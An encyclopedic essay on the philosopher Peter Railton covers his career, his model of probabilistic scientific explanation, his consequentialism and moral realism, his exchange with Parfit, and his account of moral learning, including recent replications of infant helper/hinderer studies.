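# Peter Railton: From Moral Realism to Ethics for Artificial Agents

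## Education, career and early work on scientific explanation

Peter Railton (born 1950) is an American moral philosopher who taught at the University of Michigan from 1979 until he retired in May 2025. Most readers first encounter his work through two articles, "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" (1984) and "Moral Realism" (1986). According to the University of Michigan's *Report of Faculty Retirement*, each has well over a thousand citations. Railton has also argued that people learn their moral intuitions from experience, and since 2016 he has applied that view to artificial intelligence.

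Railton has worked in two branches of moral philosophy, normative ethics and metaethics. Normative ethics is the study of which acts are right and which ways of living are good. One of its main positions is consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on how good its consequences are. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, whether any are true, and how anyone could know them. Moral realism, a position in metaethics, is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's opinion of them. Naturalism in ethics is the view that moral facts are part of the natural world and that people know them through experience, as they know other facts about it. Some realists reject naturalism and think that moral facts lie outside nature. Railton is a realist, a naturalist and a consequentialist.

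### Career

Railton received his A.B. in philosophy from Harvard in 1971 and began graduate work at Princeton in 1974. His adviser there was the metaphysician David Lewis. According to Railton's *Curriculum Vitae*, his thesis was titled *Explaining Explanation: A Realist Account of Scientific Explanation and Understanding*. Michigan hired him as an assistant professor in 1979, a year before Princeton awarded his Ph.D. He became an associate professor in 1983 and a full professor in 1990. He spent his whole teaching career at Michigan, apart from visiting posts at Berkeley and Princeton.

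He ended that career with three titles. The Arthur F. Thurnau Professorship, which he held from 1989, is a teaching honour that recognises tenured faculty for "outstanding contributions to undergraduate education", according to the University of Michigan's *General Information* page on the award. The John Stephenson Perrin Professorship, from 2001, is an endowed chair in the College of Literature, Science, and the Arts. In 2014 he became Gregory S. Kavka Distinguished University Professor, one of eight people to receive a distinguished professorship that year, according to the department's announcement, *Peter Railton Receives One of the University's Top Honors* (University of Michigan, 2014). That is the university's highest faculty rank, and the department's newsletter, Michigan Philosophy News' *The Grue* (2025), calls holding all three titles rare.

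Railton retired on 31 May 2025, and the university's regents named him professor emeritus. Many web pages about him are out of date. One University of Michigan profile, still online in July 2026, lists him as graduate admissions chair and as on sabbatical in the autumn of 2019. He and his colleague Sarah Buss are due to give Michigan's Tanner Lectures in 2027–28.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected Railton in 2004, and the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters elected him in 2016. In 2011–12 he was president of the Central Division of the American Philosophical Association, the main professional body for philosophers in the United States. In 2018 he gave the John Locke Lectures at Oxford, a series that began in 1950 and is among the most prestigious in philosophy. According to the abstract in the University of Oxford's *(1/6) 2018 John Locke Lectures*, he discussed how beliefs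 and desires can respond to reasons when they are not themselves products of reasoning. Some beliefs and desires cannot be products of reasoning, because otherwise every piece of reasoning would need another behind it. He returned to Oxford in 2022 to give the Uehiro Lectures, by which time he was writing about artificial intelligence.

In *Innocent Abroad* (2015), his Dewey Lecture to the Central Division, Railton spoke about his depression and urged other established academics, men especially, to be open about theirs. The audience gave him two standing ovations, as Flaherty (2015) reported in *Leading philosophy professor reveals battle with depression*.

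### Explaining what happens by chance

Railton worked on scientific explanation before he turned to ethics. It was the subject of his thesis and his first two major papers, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Peter A. Railton* page still lists it among his contributions, alongside his defence of moral realism.

Carl Hempel's work dominated the study of scientific explanation when Railton entered the field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Explanation* traces the modern debate to Hempel's deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means having to do with laws). On this model, to explain an event is to deduce that it happened from general laws and particular facts. For example, the law that copper expands when heated and the fact that someone heated a copper rod together explain why the rod grew longer. In *Explanation and Metaphysical Controversy*, Railton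 (1989) recalled that a decade earlier nearly everyone working on explanation began by looking for counterexamples to Hempel.

Chance events cannot be explained by deducing them from laws, because no law entails that a random process will turn out one way and not another. Hempel therefore proposed a separate, inductive model for them, in which one explains a chance event by citing a statistical law that makes it highly probable.

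Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, argued that this was the wrong repair. In one of his examples, 99% of people with infectious mononucleosis develop swollen lymph glands, and the disease produces the swelling by a genuinely random process. Jones falls ill and his glands swell. On Hempel's model, the 99% figure explains the swelling, but if his glands had not swollen, there would have been no explanation. Now suppose Jones's records show an earlier bout without swelling, and that such patients have a 90% chance of escaping it again. Hempel's model then requires us to drop the original explanation, although only his doctors' knowledge has changed. Hempel accepted this consequence. He required explainers to use the narrowest class of cases for which their current beliefs give a different probability (the "requirement of maximal specificity"), and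 he held that statistical explanations of single events are always relative to a state of knowledge.

Railton thought that both features, the demand for high probability and the dependence on what people happen to know, came from treating an explanation as an argument that the event was to be expected. He imagined a random wheel with 99 red stops and one black. It seems absurd that science could explain the wheel's halting on red but not its halting on black. On Hempel's model, nobody could even explain its halting at any particular stop, since each is improbable, though it must halt at one of them. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already objected that the explanation is the same whatever the outcome, namely that the process is random and follows a particular law. But Jeffrey made an exception for outcomes so probable that they can be treated as certain. Railton saw no reason for this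 exception. Someone making a decision can safely ignore a minute chance, but very improbable events sometimes happen, and then they need explaining.

Railton also started from the view that a good explanation describes a mechanism, so a law is often not enough to explain an event, even where chance plays no part. A falling barometer predicts bad weather without explaining it. One can add that falling atmospheric pressure lowers the barometer and is followed by bad weather. This names a cause, but Railton still found it a poor explanation because it leaves out how the drop in pressure changes the weather.

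Together, these two ideas form what Railton called the deductive-nomological-probabilistic model. He illustrated it with the decay of uranium-238. A single nucleus, *u*, has emitted an alpha particle during a short interval of length θ. The mean life of these nuclei is 6.5 billion years, so the chance that a given one decays within a particular year is about one in 6.5 billion. Railton explains the decay of *u* as follows.

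1. Derive the relevant law from a theory of the mechanism. An alpha particle inside the nucleus has an energy of about 4.2 million electronvolts, and the energy barrier around it stands at 24.2 million. In classical physics the particle could never get out. Solving Schrödinger's equation for the nucleus shows that in quantum mechanics it has a small probability of "tunnelling" through. With some simplifying assumptions about the nucleus, this gives the decay constant λ, the probability of decay per unit of time for one nucleus.
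2. State the law. Every uranium-238 nucleus has probability 1 − exp(−λt) of emitting an alpha particle in any interval of length t, unless outside radiation disturbs it. (The term exp(−λt) is the probability that the nucleus survives the interval. Its age makes no difference.)
3. State the facts of the case: *u* was a uranium-238 nucleus, and no outside radiation reached it.
4. Deduce that *u* had probability 1 − exp(−λθ) of decaying in the interval.
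5. Add, in parentheses, that it did decay.

The last step, the addendum, does not follow from the others, and Railton insisted that it must not. If it did, the decay would not have happened by chance. This is why he said that explanations are "accounts, not arguments". Without the addendum, one has explained why the nucleus had a certain probability of decaying, but not the decay itself. With it, one can also explain further things, such as the mark that the particle left on a photographic plate. The account still gives no reason why the nucleus decayed instead of staying intact. On Railton's view there is no such reason, because the decay happened by chance.

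The model also drops Hempel's view that a statistical explanation holds only relative to what is known at the time. Suppose physicists discovered that uranium-238 nuclei come in two hidden types with different decay constants. Hempel would say the old explanation was no longer specific enough, while Railton would say it had been false all along, because its law gave every nucleus a probability that none of them had.

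Much of this seems right, but it requires the probabilities in the model to be real features of individual nuclei, physical tendencies of a certain strength, which philosophers call propensities. Railton admitted that propensities are "notoriously unclear" and that his model depends on them. Some critics held that a probability must be a prediction about long-run frequencies, or else no observation could count against it. He answered that the laws themselves make it very unlikely that every long run will match its probability, so one cannot demand a perfect match. That is a good answer to the critics' demand, but it does not explain what a propensity is.

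Another worry is the model's scope. The probabilities in coin tosses, life-insurance tables and weather forecasts probably reflect ignorance of the details rather than real chance in the underlying process, so the model does not apply to them. Railton accepted this in 1978, along with the fact that the model covers some cases one would not expect. When someone opens a switch and the light goes out, for example, there is a tiny chance that enough nearby atoms will decay at that moment to keep it glowing, so even here the full explanation is probabilistic.

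### Partial explanations

Three years later, Railton (1981) addressed a more practical difficulty in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*. Scientists hardly ever give explanations as long as his model requires. For example, someone might explain a Geiger counter's clicking by saying that the rock beside it contains uranium. This statement includes no law or derivation, but it is plainly an explanation of some kind.

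Railton proposed thinking of the complete explanation as an "ideal text", which nobody will ever write out in full. A remark explains something to the extent that it gives accurate information about that text, meaning that it would help someone who understood the concepts but did not know the text to reconstruct part of it. Explanation therefore comes in degrees. The remark about uranium conveys a little information, and a physics textbook conveys much more. Railton conceded that he had no proper theory of this sort of information, and he accepted that, by his definition, even the remark that the ideal text has more than a hundred words would count as a very slight explanation. The lack of such a theory looks like a real gap, since his account depends mostly on the notion of information.

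The same paper has an example, borrowed from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, that is a harder test of the 1978 model than the uranium example. A healthy milkweed plant has a probability of .9999 of surviving the next 24 hours. A gardener sprays it with a herbicide that cuts the probability to .05, and a day later the plant is still alive. On Railton's account, the spraying is part of the explanation of the plant's survival, even though it made survival much less likely, because it left the plant with a .05 chance of lasting the day, and by chance the plant lasted. Railton agreed that it would be strained to call the spraying a cause of the survival, and he concluded that probabilistic explanation is not just a kind of causal explanation.

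Railton also used the idea of an ideal text to soften his earlier view of processes without real chance. In classical physics, the molecules of a gas follow deterministic laws, but physicists use statistics to explain the gas's drift towards equilibrium. Railton's 1978 account implied that these statistics had no role in bringing the drift about. He still thought so in 1981, but added that they convey something true about the causal process, namely that almost any starting arrangement of the molecules leads to the same result. He compared this to learning that a world war would have come about even if no bomb had gone off in Sarajevo. Similarly, a correlation between cotton dust and lung disease among mill workers can be informative because it identifies a substance involved in causing the disease.

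According to the university's retirement memoir, the two papers "fundamentally changed the way philosophers think about explanation", though such memoirs tend to be generous. The model still has defenders, including Cuffaro, who considers it exceptionally promising. It also faces counterexamples in which an intervening cause brings about the event, and an account that meets all of the model's conditions fails to explain it.

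### From explanation to moral facts

Both papers offer an account of explanation that a moral realist can use, though neither is about morality. In 1981 Railton wrote that the ideal text for an event would include "all levels of analysis", connected by reduction and supervenience. (One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does, as the temperature of a gas cannot change unless something about its molecules does.) The complete explanation of a historical event would therefore go beyond particles, with historians and anthropologists supplying parts of it as well as chemists.

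If moral facts are natural facts about people's psychology and circumstances, they could also have a place in such a text. Whether they do matters a good deal to a naturalist, because anyone who says that people know moral facts through experience needs those facts to affect experience. A sceptic can reply that they don't, because only moral beliefs have an effect: a man who protests against a law because he thinks it unjust would have protested even if he had been mistaken.

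In *Naturalism and prescriptivity*, Railton (1989) drew attention to explanations that are harder to treat in this way. For example, people say that someone is less prone to wild swings of enthusiasm and disappointment now that experience has given him a clearer idea of what is good for him. This explanation involves his beliefs and, it seems, their having become more accurate, which is possible only if there is something for them to be accurate about. The example concerns a person's own good, which is not yet morality, and ordinary talk may be wrong about what explains what. Railton had tried to extend the argument to right and wrong three years earlier, in "Moral Realism", and he was still writing about it in 1998, in "Moral Explanation and Moral Objectivity".

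## Moral realism and consequentialism: the papers of 1984 and 1986

The account of right and wrong in "Moral Realism" is consequentialist. Two years earlier, in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) had defended consequentialism against the charge that it spoils love and friendship. The paper begins with an invented husband, John, who takes wonderful care of his wife, Anne. When a friend praises him, John says that people should help each other when they are well placed to do so, that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else does, and that he is so fond of her that helping her is no great burden.

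John is neither cold nor selfish, but Anne might reasonably be hurt to hear this. She might have hoped that "It's Anne" would be reason enough for him. Railton called John's condition alienation, a separation between a person's affections and the reasoning he acts on. People who aren't consequentialists can suffer from it too. In another example, Lisa thanks her friend Helen for seeing her through a depression, and Helen replies that Lisa deserved the help after all she had done for Helen. Helen is thinking about what friends owe each other, not about good results, and Lisa may still find her answer chilling.

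Railton thought it would be "too little too late" to advise John to count closeness among the good results he considers, because the trouble lies in how John looks at his marriage, and the advice would not change that.

### Acting from love and acting for the best

Railton's solution draws on the example of a tennis player so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A professional tells him to devote himself to the game itself. He does so, comes to enjoy tennis for its own sake, and plays better. He still wants to win, and he would have dropped the new approach if his play had suffered, but he no longer plays with winning in mind.

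Railton argued that a consequentialist can treat the general good in the same way, once we separate two views. Subjective consequentialism is a decision procedure in which a person facing any choice tries to work out which available act would do the most good, and then does it. Objective consequentialism is a standard of rightness, by which an act is right if it would in fact do the most good of those available. Someone who accepts the standard need not follow the procedure, because calculating itself has good or bad results. In an emergency it wastes time. A timid employee who deliberates about asking for a raise will lose his nerve. Anyone who tries to calculate how long to deliberate must first calculate how long to spend on that calculation, and so on without end.

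Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to leading a life that meets the consequentialist standard but has no special attachment to calculation. His example is Juan, who says of his wife, "I love Linda. I even like her." When a friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping, Juan answers that the world is better when people can have marriages like his, and that nobody could have one if everyone were always asking who was neediest. He adds that family cannot always come first. Juan acts from love, but he would try to live differently if he thought his life morally indefensible. Railton called this a counterfactual condition on Juan's motives, because it concerns what Juan would do if things were different.

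Railton argued that Juan can care about Linda for her own sake even if his commitment to her depends on a condition. He thought people who doubt this confuse caring about something for its own sake with putting it above everything else. A parent can be devoted to both a spouse and a child for their own sakes, although at most one commitment can prevail when the two conflict.

He then considered a harder case. Juan and Linda live apart and usually meet every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he decides to make an extra trip to see her. The fare could instead pay for Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Juan knows that the well would do more good, even allowing for Linda's unhappiness and his own guilt. Railton accepted that Juan acts wrongly by making the trip. But to stay at home and donate the fare, Juan would have to be less devoted to Linda, and he might then become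 cynical and self-centred and do less good over his whole life. So Juan may have the character he ought to have, even though it sometimes leads him to do what he knows is wrong.

"Wrong" here means only that a better act was available, and Railton treated blame as a separate question. The argument depends on a guess about psychology, that people who love less will do less good, and Railton said only that this may be true.

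Railton applied the separation of standard and procedure even to extreme cases. If a demon punished mankind for every departure from Kant's ethics, consequentialists would have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase consequentialism from human memory. He thought consequentialism could still be true, since whether a theory is true and whether people should believe it are different questions. Some philosophers hold that a moral theory must be one that people can openly teach without violating it. Railton answered that this requirement begs the question, because it exempts the act of teaching a theory from judgment by its consequences.

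Railton had less to say about the objection that consequentialism is too demanding. The philosopher Bernard Williams, who pressed it hardest, thought consequentialism would force most of us to give up the projects that matter most to us. Railton replied that the burden depends on how society is arranged. After an earthquake, everyone may have to help if there is no disaster relief, but amateurs would mostly get in the way of a good public system. He admitted that this reply addresses the disruption of people's lives better than the size of the demand.

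### Whether a sophisticated consequentialist can be a friend

Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argued that Railton had misplaced the problem by changing the consequentialist's motives, because a relationship also depends on the conditions under which someone would end it. A man may enjoy a colleague's company and help her gladly, yet be prepared to drop her as soon as he could do more good elsewhere. On their view he is not her friend, even if his feelings are warm, and Juan is in the same position because of his counterfactual condition.

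Elinor Mason replied in *Can an indirect consequentialist be a real friend?* (1998) that a person disposed to end friendships whenever they ceased to be optimal would have only alienated friendships. She concluded that, if real friendship is worth having, a consequentialist should acquire a disposition to stick by friends and apply Railton's condition to that disposition instead of to each friendship. The consequentialist would give up the disposition only in extreme circumstances. Mason's example is Sam, who catches a disease that makes him violent and a pathological liar.

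Mason's reply protects some friendships that ought to end. The main counterexample in Woodcock (2010), *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?*, comes from Robert Card. A friend is drawing you into crime and drug use, and you cannot help him by staying. On Mason's account, you should leave him only if you ought to give up friendship altogether. Woodcock proposed that the consequentialist review particular friendships often enough to avoid indefensible loyalty, but not so often that she can never commit herself. He admitted that nobody has a formula for this. He also offered the American campaigner Ralph Nader as a warning. Nader reportedly had few close relationships and worked for public causes for more than fifty years without burning out. It seems that at least some people can do a great deal of good without the friendships that Railton's argument was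 meant to justify.

Woodcock's middle position seems the best of these answers. Most people would end a friendship with someone who turned out to be a murderer, and nobody thinks this makes them false friends, so a moral condition on friendship cannot be a fault in itself. The consequentialist's condition is still troubling because it can require someone to end a friendship when the friend has done nothing wrong and strangers elsewhere just need more help.

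Another reply to Anne is that John's outlook doesn't have to be so impersonal. Utilitarianism.net's *The Alienation Objection* describes a "subsumption strategy", on which a utilitarian's motives already include direct concern for particular people. On this view, wanting everyone's good includes wanting Anne's good for her sake. This would make John less cold, but it gives him no reason to care more about Anne than about anyone else.

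### What is good for a person

In 1984 Railton assumed that some things are good, and tentatively listed happiness, knowledge, purposeful activity, autonomy, solidarity, respect and beauty. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) tried to say what makes something good for someone. He wanted facts that exist whether or not anyone believes in them ("independence") and that affect people in ways that shape what they think and do ("feedback"). People believe in an external world on much the same grounds, because it explains their experience and often upsets their expectations.

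Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagined Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and reasons without error. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. On Railton's full-information account of a person's good, what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you would want you to want in your actual situation. The account relies on what Lonnie-Plus wants for Lonnie, rather than for himself, because their needs differ. Lonnie-Plus has no use for more information, for example, but he might well want Lonnie to get some.

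Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body and surroundings, not because of Lonnie-Plus's opinion. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would have that opinion. Railton compared this with radioactive decay, which he had used in his work on explanation. An ideally informed person would give a decay the right probability because of the physics, but that person's judgment does not determine the physics.

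These facts can also explain what happens to people. Tad, another traveller in the same condition, wants clear fluids, drinks them and recovers, while Lonnie stays listless. Tad does better because his wants match his interests. Believing that they match would not be enough, since Lonnie could believe the same about his desire for milk.

Railton then described how wants can come to match interests. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Still craving something familiar, he notices a sign for 7-Up, buys a few bottles and feels better by the next morning. After several such trips, he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill abroad, although he may never learn why they help. Railton called this the wants/interests mechanism. He thought something like it must exist, because creatures that could not bring their wants at all close to their needs would not have survived long. He also thought that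 it was unreliable and that many people live their whole lives without recognising some of their deepest interests.

Lonnie's case is easy because one fact about his stomach settles it. David Sobel objected in 1994 that no single adviser could know what every life open to a person would be like. Someone who grows up Amish and knows no other way of life has a kind of experience that no one who has tried the alternatives can have. Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that gaining so much information might change a person's character to the point where her actual self would have no reason to defer to the person she would become.

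Railton had anticipated part of this. He conceded that informing a person might disturb the desires one hoped to measure, and suggested working out the adviser's wants through a series of small changes in belief, if their order made no difference. He called this condition "a big 'if'". Sobel's example is a reason to doubt that it holds, since the order in which someone encounters different lives can affect what she makes of them. Railton could still say that the adviser is only an indicator, and that facts about the person determine her good. But the adviser was supposed to tell us which facts count. The account therefore works much better for needs such as water and sleep than for choosing between a life in a monastery and one in politics.

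Zhuang (2025) made a related criticism of Railton's account of intrinsic interests, the things that are good for someone apart from any further interest they serve. Zhuang argued that the account either fails to explain why these interests should have authority over the person or is circular. Railton had explained their authority psychologically. He held that someone who became vividly convinced that, if she knew all the facts, she would not want herself to want something would normally feel this as a reason against pursuing it. Most people do react this way, but that does not show that they are right to.

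### From a person's good to right and wrong

A sceptic about morality could accept everything so far and still deny that anything is right or wrong. Facts about what ought to happen seem to explain nothing, since what actually happens depends on how things are. Railton answered with the example of a roof that collapses under heavy snow. A builder might say that the rafters ought to have been two-by-eights instead of two-by-sixes. This "ought" expresses a fact about how things are, namely that a roof of that design needs thicker rafters to hold that much snow.

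The moral "ought" works similarly on his view. An individual acts rationally by pursuing their ends effectively, and acts rightly by doing what would be rational if the interests of everyone affected counted equally and all the relevant facts were known. Railton called this second standard "social rationality". The interests that count are people's real interests, as the full-information account defines them, so a slave's contentment would not show that slavery served his interests. The definition also assumes that one can compare different people's interests. Railton thought fully informed people would largely agree about whether it would matter more to be in one person's place with one interest satisfied or in another's place with a different one satisfied, but he admitted that this was a strong assumption.

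He then argued that when a society departs from this standard by neglecting a group's interests, the group's members are liable to become dissatisfied. Their discontent may have no effect for a long time, because they may not know what they are missing or may be too scattered or frightened to organise. If repression weakens or they gain new resources, they can press the society to take their interests into account. Railton's examples include rebellions against feudalism and movements for the vote, religious freedom and collective bargaining.

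Railton answers the sceptic who says that only moral beliefs have effects. If a society neglects some of its members while everyone in it believes it is just, morale may fall and authority may weaken before anyone changes their mind. The neglect then helps to explain why some people eventually come to think the society unjust.

Railton offered some historical evidence "with trepidation". Moral concern has tended to spread from the tribe towards the whole species, and moral thinking has come to depend less on divine commands and codes of honour and more on human interests. Rules against theft and violence were established before rules against slavery and caste. His theory predicts this order. Almost anyone can rob a neighbour, so almost everyone gains from a rule against theft, whereas slaves have little power over their masters. He did not claim that history always improves; plantation slavery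 in the New World began late and lasted for centuries.

The obvious weakness is that this pressure comes from groups that can make trouble. Children and future generations cannot make trouble, as Railton noted, so their interests count only when others take them up. He also conceded that such broad trends cannot distinguish his standard from close rivals, such as one that takes into account how benefits are distributed as well as their total. The history gives little support to the claim that everyone's interests should count equally, though it may show that neglecting people has consequences.

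Brian Leiter went further in 2001 and denied that moral facts belong in the best explanation of anything. A historian can say that people rebelled because they were hungry, ill-treated and at last able to organise, and adding that their treatment was unjust seems to add nothing to the explanation. Railton's 1986 paper contains a reply. Physics can explain why atoms combine as they do, but chemical valence can explain it too, because valence consists in physical facts. Likewise, if injustice consists in the neglect of people's interests, then a historian who mentions the neglect has already mentioned the injustice. This is a good reply to the claim that moral facts would add nothing to explanations, but it works only if injustice is the neglect of interests, and the explanation alone cannot establish that.

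### Moore's question and the knave

G. E. Moore's "open question argument" of 1903 casts doubt on that identification. Moore held that for any natural property, one can sensibly ask whether a thing that has it is good. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasant things are good would be like asking whether bachelors are unmarried. One can also sensibly ask whether a practice that counts everyone's interests equally is right.

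Railton agreed that nothing could close such questions. His definitions were "reforming" proposals about how to use the words, and he thought people should judge them by their results. A good definition should preserve most of what people use the word for, including its power to guide them, and should help build explanatory theories. So a definition can succeed even if someone can still doubt it, but it also depends on evidence. Railton said that readers who found his social history unpersuasive should find the definitions unpersuasive too.

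Another objection is that moral facts ought to give everyone a reason to act, and moral facts as Railton describes them do not. Railton accepted this, but denied that morality requires such reasons for everyone. Hume described a "sensible knave" who cheats whenever he gains by it. Railton imagined the knave saying, "Yes, my attitude is unjust," and then asking why that should matter to him. The knave understands justice perfectly well and even relies on the concept when he makes his plans, but he does not care about being just.

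For Railton, the knave still has a duty to be just, because duties depend on everyone's interests. He compared morality with logic, where two beliefs about long-forgotten acquaintances can be contradictory even if the person who holds them has no good reason to spend weeks finding and correcting the error. If duties did depend on a person's desires, he added, people could escape them by having bad enough desires. This seems right, though it leaves morality with less authority than many realists want. Railton himself allowed at the start of the paper that his realism might not make morality "serious enough". He drew the practical lesson that people should change social arrangements so that acting morally more often serves the ends they already have.

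### The exchange with Derek Parfit

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit was a realist, but in *On What Matters* he rejected naturalism and argued that if it were true, nothing would really matter, according to a 2018 review of *Does Anything Really Matter?* in *Philosophy in Review*. The book, edited by the philosopher Peter Singer, collects replies to Parfit. Most of the contributors were philosophers whom Parfit had criticised at length, as Sepielli reported in another review. Railton contributed the chapter "Two Sides of the Metaethical Mountain" (2017).

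The title adapts an image of Parfit's, in which Kantians and consequentialists climb the same mountain from different sides. Railton suggested that he and Parfit were doing the same in metaethics. In a 2020 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems*, he explained that he had first taken Parfit to believe in special non-natural features of the world that gave things their value. But Parfit agreed that pain is bad because of what it is like, which is a natural feature. Parfit thought that only the concept of badness was irreducible, and Railton agreed that it was.

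Railton explained the point by comparing value with the concept of an organism. Biologists describe organisms by functions such as metabolism and reproduction, and nobody can translate these descriptions into particle physics, because living things might be made of silicon instead of carbon. Silicon creatures that reproduced, mutated and competed would show much the same population dynamics as creatures on Earth. Yet every organism is a physical system, with no vital spirit added, and biologists can accept all this and still believe that organisms are real. In the same way, Railton said, natural states of affairs can be good or bad although no description in purely natural terms means the same as "good" or "bad".

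This is compatible with the natural definitions of goodness and rightness that he gave in 1986, because he offered them as reforms and never said that they captured what people already mean. The comparison also gives him a better answer to Moore. If the moral concept and the natural one are different, one can always ask whether a thing that satisfies the natural concept is good, even if its natural features are all that make it good.

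Parfit accepted the proposal in the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017), where he called his own position "Non-Realist Cognitivism". On this view there are irreducibly normative truths, but no strange entities are needed to make them true. He argued that a third theory, the expressivism of Railton's colleague Allan Gibbard, could also be part of the agreement. The publisher's description on Schweitzer Online presents this convergence as support for all three theories, but the support is rather weak, since each theory had to be widened before they agreed. A review of the volume in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* was also cautious, calling Railton and Gibbard more concessive than other contributors "at least in tone".

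Railton and Parfit still disagreed about how people know moral truths. Parfit thought people could know the basic ones a priori, by reason alone, much as they know mathematical truths. Singer agrees with Parfit on this, though Railton remarked in the Future of Life Institute interview that Singer's rationalism and his own naturalism lead to similar moral conclusions. Railton thinks people start with assumptions, such as that pain is bad, and revise them through experience, argument and discussion, as scientists do. He therefore regards moral intuition as learned knowledge rather than a direct grasp of self-evident truths. This difference affects what can count as evidence in ethics. In 1986 Railton had proposed treating the history of social practices, with due caution, as "something like experimental evidence" about which of them are right. If the basic moral truths are a priori, that history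 can show how people came to recognise them, but people don't need it to establish that they are true.

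## How people learn to judge right and wrong

Railton holds that people know moral truths through experience, so he needs to explain how experience teaches them. In 1986 he explained how a traveller's wants can come to match his needs, but he said much less about how people come to see that an act is wrong. He took up this question in the 2010s, when some psychologists were giving philosophers new reasons to distrust their moral intuitions. A moral intuition is a quick moral judgment that feels compelling even though the person often cannot say what it is based on. Philosophers often test their theories against these intuitions, so it matters whether they contain any knowledge.

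### Gut reactions

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex once while travelling together. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy the experience, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say this was wrong. When asked why, they mention birth defects or emotional damage, which the story seems to rule out, and some then admit that they have no good reason but stick to their verdict. Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding". He attributed it to a flash of disgust that evolved to prevent inbreeding, and he thought most moral judgment worked in a similar way. In *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, Fine (2006) summarised Haidt's view that private moral reasoning is biased and mainly justifies what intuition has already decided.

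In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) answered that Haidt and others had misunderstood the affective system in the brain, which registers things as good or bad for a creature and adjusts its attention, motivation and action to match. They described it as a set of fast, automatic buttons. Railton thought neuroscience increasingly showed it to be a flexible learning system that keeps revising its estimates of what is good and bad in the creature's surroundings.

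In one of his examples, which the psychologist Joshua Greene (2017) retold in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, a defence lawyer has overwhelming evidence on her side but senses that she is losing the jury, though she cannot say why. The feeling grows until she drops her usual detached style, speaks from the heart and wins. Her feeling came from long experience of people, and was neither a reflex nor a reasoned conclusion.

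In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2017) changed Haidt's story so that the brother and sister, now called Janet and Matt, play Russian roulette instead. Neither is hurt, they enjoy it, and they feel closer afterwards. They obviously still should not have done it, because they took a terrible risk for a bit of fun. Railton suggested that Haidt's subjects may also have been responding to risk, since Julie and Mark could have done each other serious psychological harm. The example shows that someone can have a good reason and express it badly, but disgust would lead to the same verdict, so it does not show that people condemn Julie and Mark because of the risk.

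### Simulating the future

Railton drew much of his case for a smarter affective system from research on foraging animals. When a rat that knows a maze reaches a fork, activity in its mental map runs ahead down one path and then the other. While the rat rests, the activity traces routes through the maze again, including shortcuts it has never taken. Recordings from single neurons also suggest that mammals' brains track the size of a reward separately from its risk and combine the two when choosing. Railton concluded that a quick feeling about what to do can be based on a lot of information.

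*Homo Prospectus* (Seligman, Railton and colleagues, 2016) extends this idea to people. Its main claim is that human success depends above all on anticipating and evaluating possible futures to guide thought and action. For instance, someone tempted to joke at a funeral may picture the widow's face and keep quiet. On this account, a moral intuition often sums up a quick simulation of what would happen and how the people involved would feel.

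Railton compared moral intuitions to a fluent speaker's sense of grammar. The speaker can tell that a sentence sounds odd without being able to state the rule it breaks, because she has learned a complex model of the language but has little insight into how it works. If moral intuitions are similar, people's failure to explain them is not evidence that they are baseless.

This is a good answer to the argument from dumbfounding, but the comparison with grammar is less helpful on whether moral intuitions are true. Competent speakers cannot all be wrong about the grammar of their own language, since their usage determines it, but a moral realist has to allow that a whole society can be wrong about slavery.

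### What a child needs to learn

The 2017 paper sets out a general theory of moral learning, by which Railton meant acquiring moral judgment through experience and general learning abilities, not mainly through taught rules or an inborn moral faculty. Calling this "learning" implies that people can get it right, and he wanted a standard of success that did not assume any particular moral theory. He therefore listed features that most theories expect of moral judgment. It should be impartial, general and consistent, rest on no one's special authority, and guide thought and action. He thought scientific inquiry had all these features too, but that morality adds a concern, for its own sake, with harm and benefit to the people affected.

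Railton's explanation of why small children develop impartial judgments starts from their need to predict the adults they depend on. Even a child who is an adult's favourite today does well to notice the favouritism, because favourites change. More generally, people's behaviour is easier to predict from their own goals and feelings than from the child's. Railton compared this with the rat's map, which records where things are in the maze as well as where they are in relation to the rat.

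But prediction alone does not produce concern for others, since a con artist also needs to know what people want. Railton therefore looked for evidence that children care about what they learn to notice. The studies he cited include these findings:

- At four to six months, infants watched a puppet struggle up a hill while another puppet helped or hindered it. They preferred the helper.
- At eight months, infants preferred a puppet that hindered a puppet that had itself been a hinderer.
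- At nine to ten months, infants who saw someone in distress began to attend more to that person and less to their own upset.
- By twelve months, infants could tell an adult who was unable to do something from one who was unwilling.
- During their second year, toddlers tried to help adults, even strangers, to finish tasks they had failed at, without any reward.
- By their fourth year, children adjusted their responses to an adult according to how much good will the adult had shown towards other people.

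The puppet studies are now much weaker evidence than they were when Railton cited them. Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, repeated the hill experiment in 37 laboratories and found that infants chose the helper about half the time, as they would by chance. This result may weaken Railton's account less than it weakens the claim that people have an inborn moral sense. Kiley Hamlin, who ran many of the original studies, had offered them as evidence of an "innate moral core", and a preference at four months would leave infants little time to have learned it.

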